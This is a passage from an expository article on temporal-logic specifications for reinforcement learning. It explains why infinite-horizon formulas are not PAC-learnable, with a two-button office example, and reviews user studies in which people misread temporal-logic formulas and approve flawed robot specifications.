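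Yang and colleagues use the standard "probably approximately correct" criterion. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that a learner can meet this criterion in every environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "Coffee now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually office" and "never a decoration" do not.

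Their argument uses pairs of environments such as two office buildings. In each, an agent stands outside an office with two buttons. In one building, each press of the left button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the right button locks the agent out forever with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. Repeatedly pressing the correct button is certain to open the door eventually, and the wrong button never opens it, so the choice makes the largest possible difference to the agent's chance of getting in.

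The agent learns which building it is in only when something happens, and the probability of this within N presses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in 100 million, a million presses give the agent only a 1% chance of seeing anything, and otherwise it has to guess. For any number of presses fixed in advance, a small enough p makes the agent's choice almost a coin toss.

There are several ways around the result, and each changes the objective, the assumptions or the guarantee:

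- **A time limit.** "Reach the office within 100 steps" takes a fixed number of steps to decide. If p is tiny, neither button is likely to work in time, so choosing the wrong one costs almost nothing. With ε = 0.01, the choice matters only if p is above about 0.0001, and 30,000 presses would then reveal the right button with 95% probability.
- **Discounting.** Giving less weight to later events has a similar effect, because very slow outcomes stop mattering. But it can also change which action is best, as it did in the earlier example with a fast, risky action and a slow, certain one.
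- **Known structure.** If the agent knows that p is at least 0.001, about 3,000 presses are enough for 95% confidence.
- **A weaker guarantee.** A learner can report an interval for its chance of success, but in the worst case the interval says nothing useful.

Many methods translate the formula into an automaton that gives rewards, with extra settings such as a discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these methods' objectives as substitutes for the formula. The best policy for the substitute is also best for the formula only in a limit that the settings can approach but never reach. A designer who uses one of these methods has therefore specified something slightly different from the formula.

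For most tasks in this field, a time limit seems the most natural answer. A person who asks for coffee wants it soon, not just eventually. The result matters more for safety rules such as "never enter the restricted area", which people often mean to hold without a time limit.

### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

The usual defence of symbolic specifications is that a person can read, test and correct a wrong one. Studies of people reading and writing temporal logic give only limited support to the claim that people can read them.

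Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, collected mistakes from 90 students and then tested three more groups. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later ran a similar study that included LTLf. The table shows the share of wrong answers when people translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The questions varied between groups, so small differences in these shares mean little.

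| Group | People | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2022 study | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2022 study | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 study | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on an AI planning course, first year | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, second year | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at an LTLf symposium | 24 | 20% | 34% |
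| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The most common writing error in the 2022 study was to leave out "always". Someone who means "whenever there is a request, coffee follows" might write request → F coffee, which covers a request only at the first step. "Until" requires the second event to happen eventually, so ¬office U coffee requires the agent to reach the coffee machine at some point. About half of the 57 students made at least one error that treated "until" as if the second event need not happen. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, in which the first condition must stop being true when the second becomes true.

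These tests involved short formulas. Someone approving a robot's specification has a harder job, because they must consider every run the specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some familiar with formal methods. Each person saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for numerical measurements and time limits. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no such plan existed.

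On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored 50% on average. People tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and they were wrong more often than right about the ones that allowed a loss. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than their own authors.

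In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the specification would always lead to a win. Some participants had to draw example runs before answering, and for some of these a program also checked whether the runs satisfied the specification. Average accuracy was 67% with drawing and checking, 66% with drawing alone and 62% with neither. The differences were not significant, and guessing would have given 50%.

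These tests are hard and the participants had little practice, so an engineer who works with one system for months may do better. Still, the results undermine the idea that a specification is safe because someone has read it. The errors in the *ARM-FM* machines are easy to explain once found, yet a critic model missed them and they were published.

Testing and correcting look more promising. People are much better at judging a single run than a whole formula. In the later study by Greenman and colleagues, students on the planning course were wrong on 2–3% of questions about whether a given trace satisfied a formula, and the symposium researchers were wrong on 8%. If a program asks people about single runs, as the query-based learners described earlier do, they don't have to read the formula. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs beside a specification, and asking people to choose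 between several specifications instead of approving one.

A specification can also be quick to correct once someone notices the problem. In *ARM-FM*, the model added the missing transition for a dropped key in response to a short comment in English. An ordinary learned reward function has no such transition for a designer to identify.

If the program shows the person each run as a list of labels, though, a delivery with a full cup and one with a third of a cup can both appear as "coffee, then office", and the person will approve both. They have to look at the cup to discover that the vocabulary needs a word for "full".
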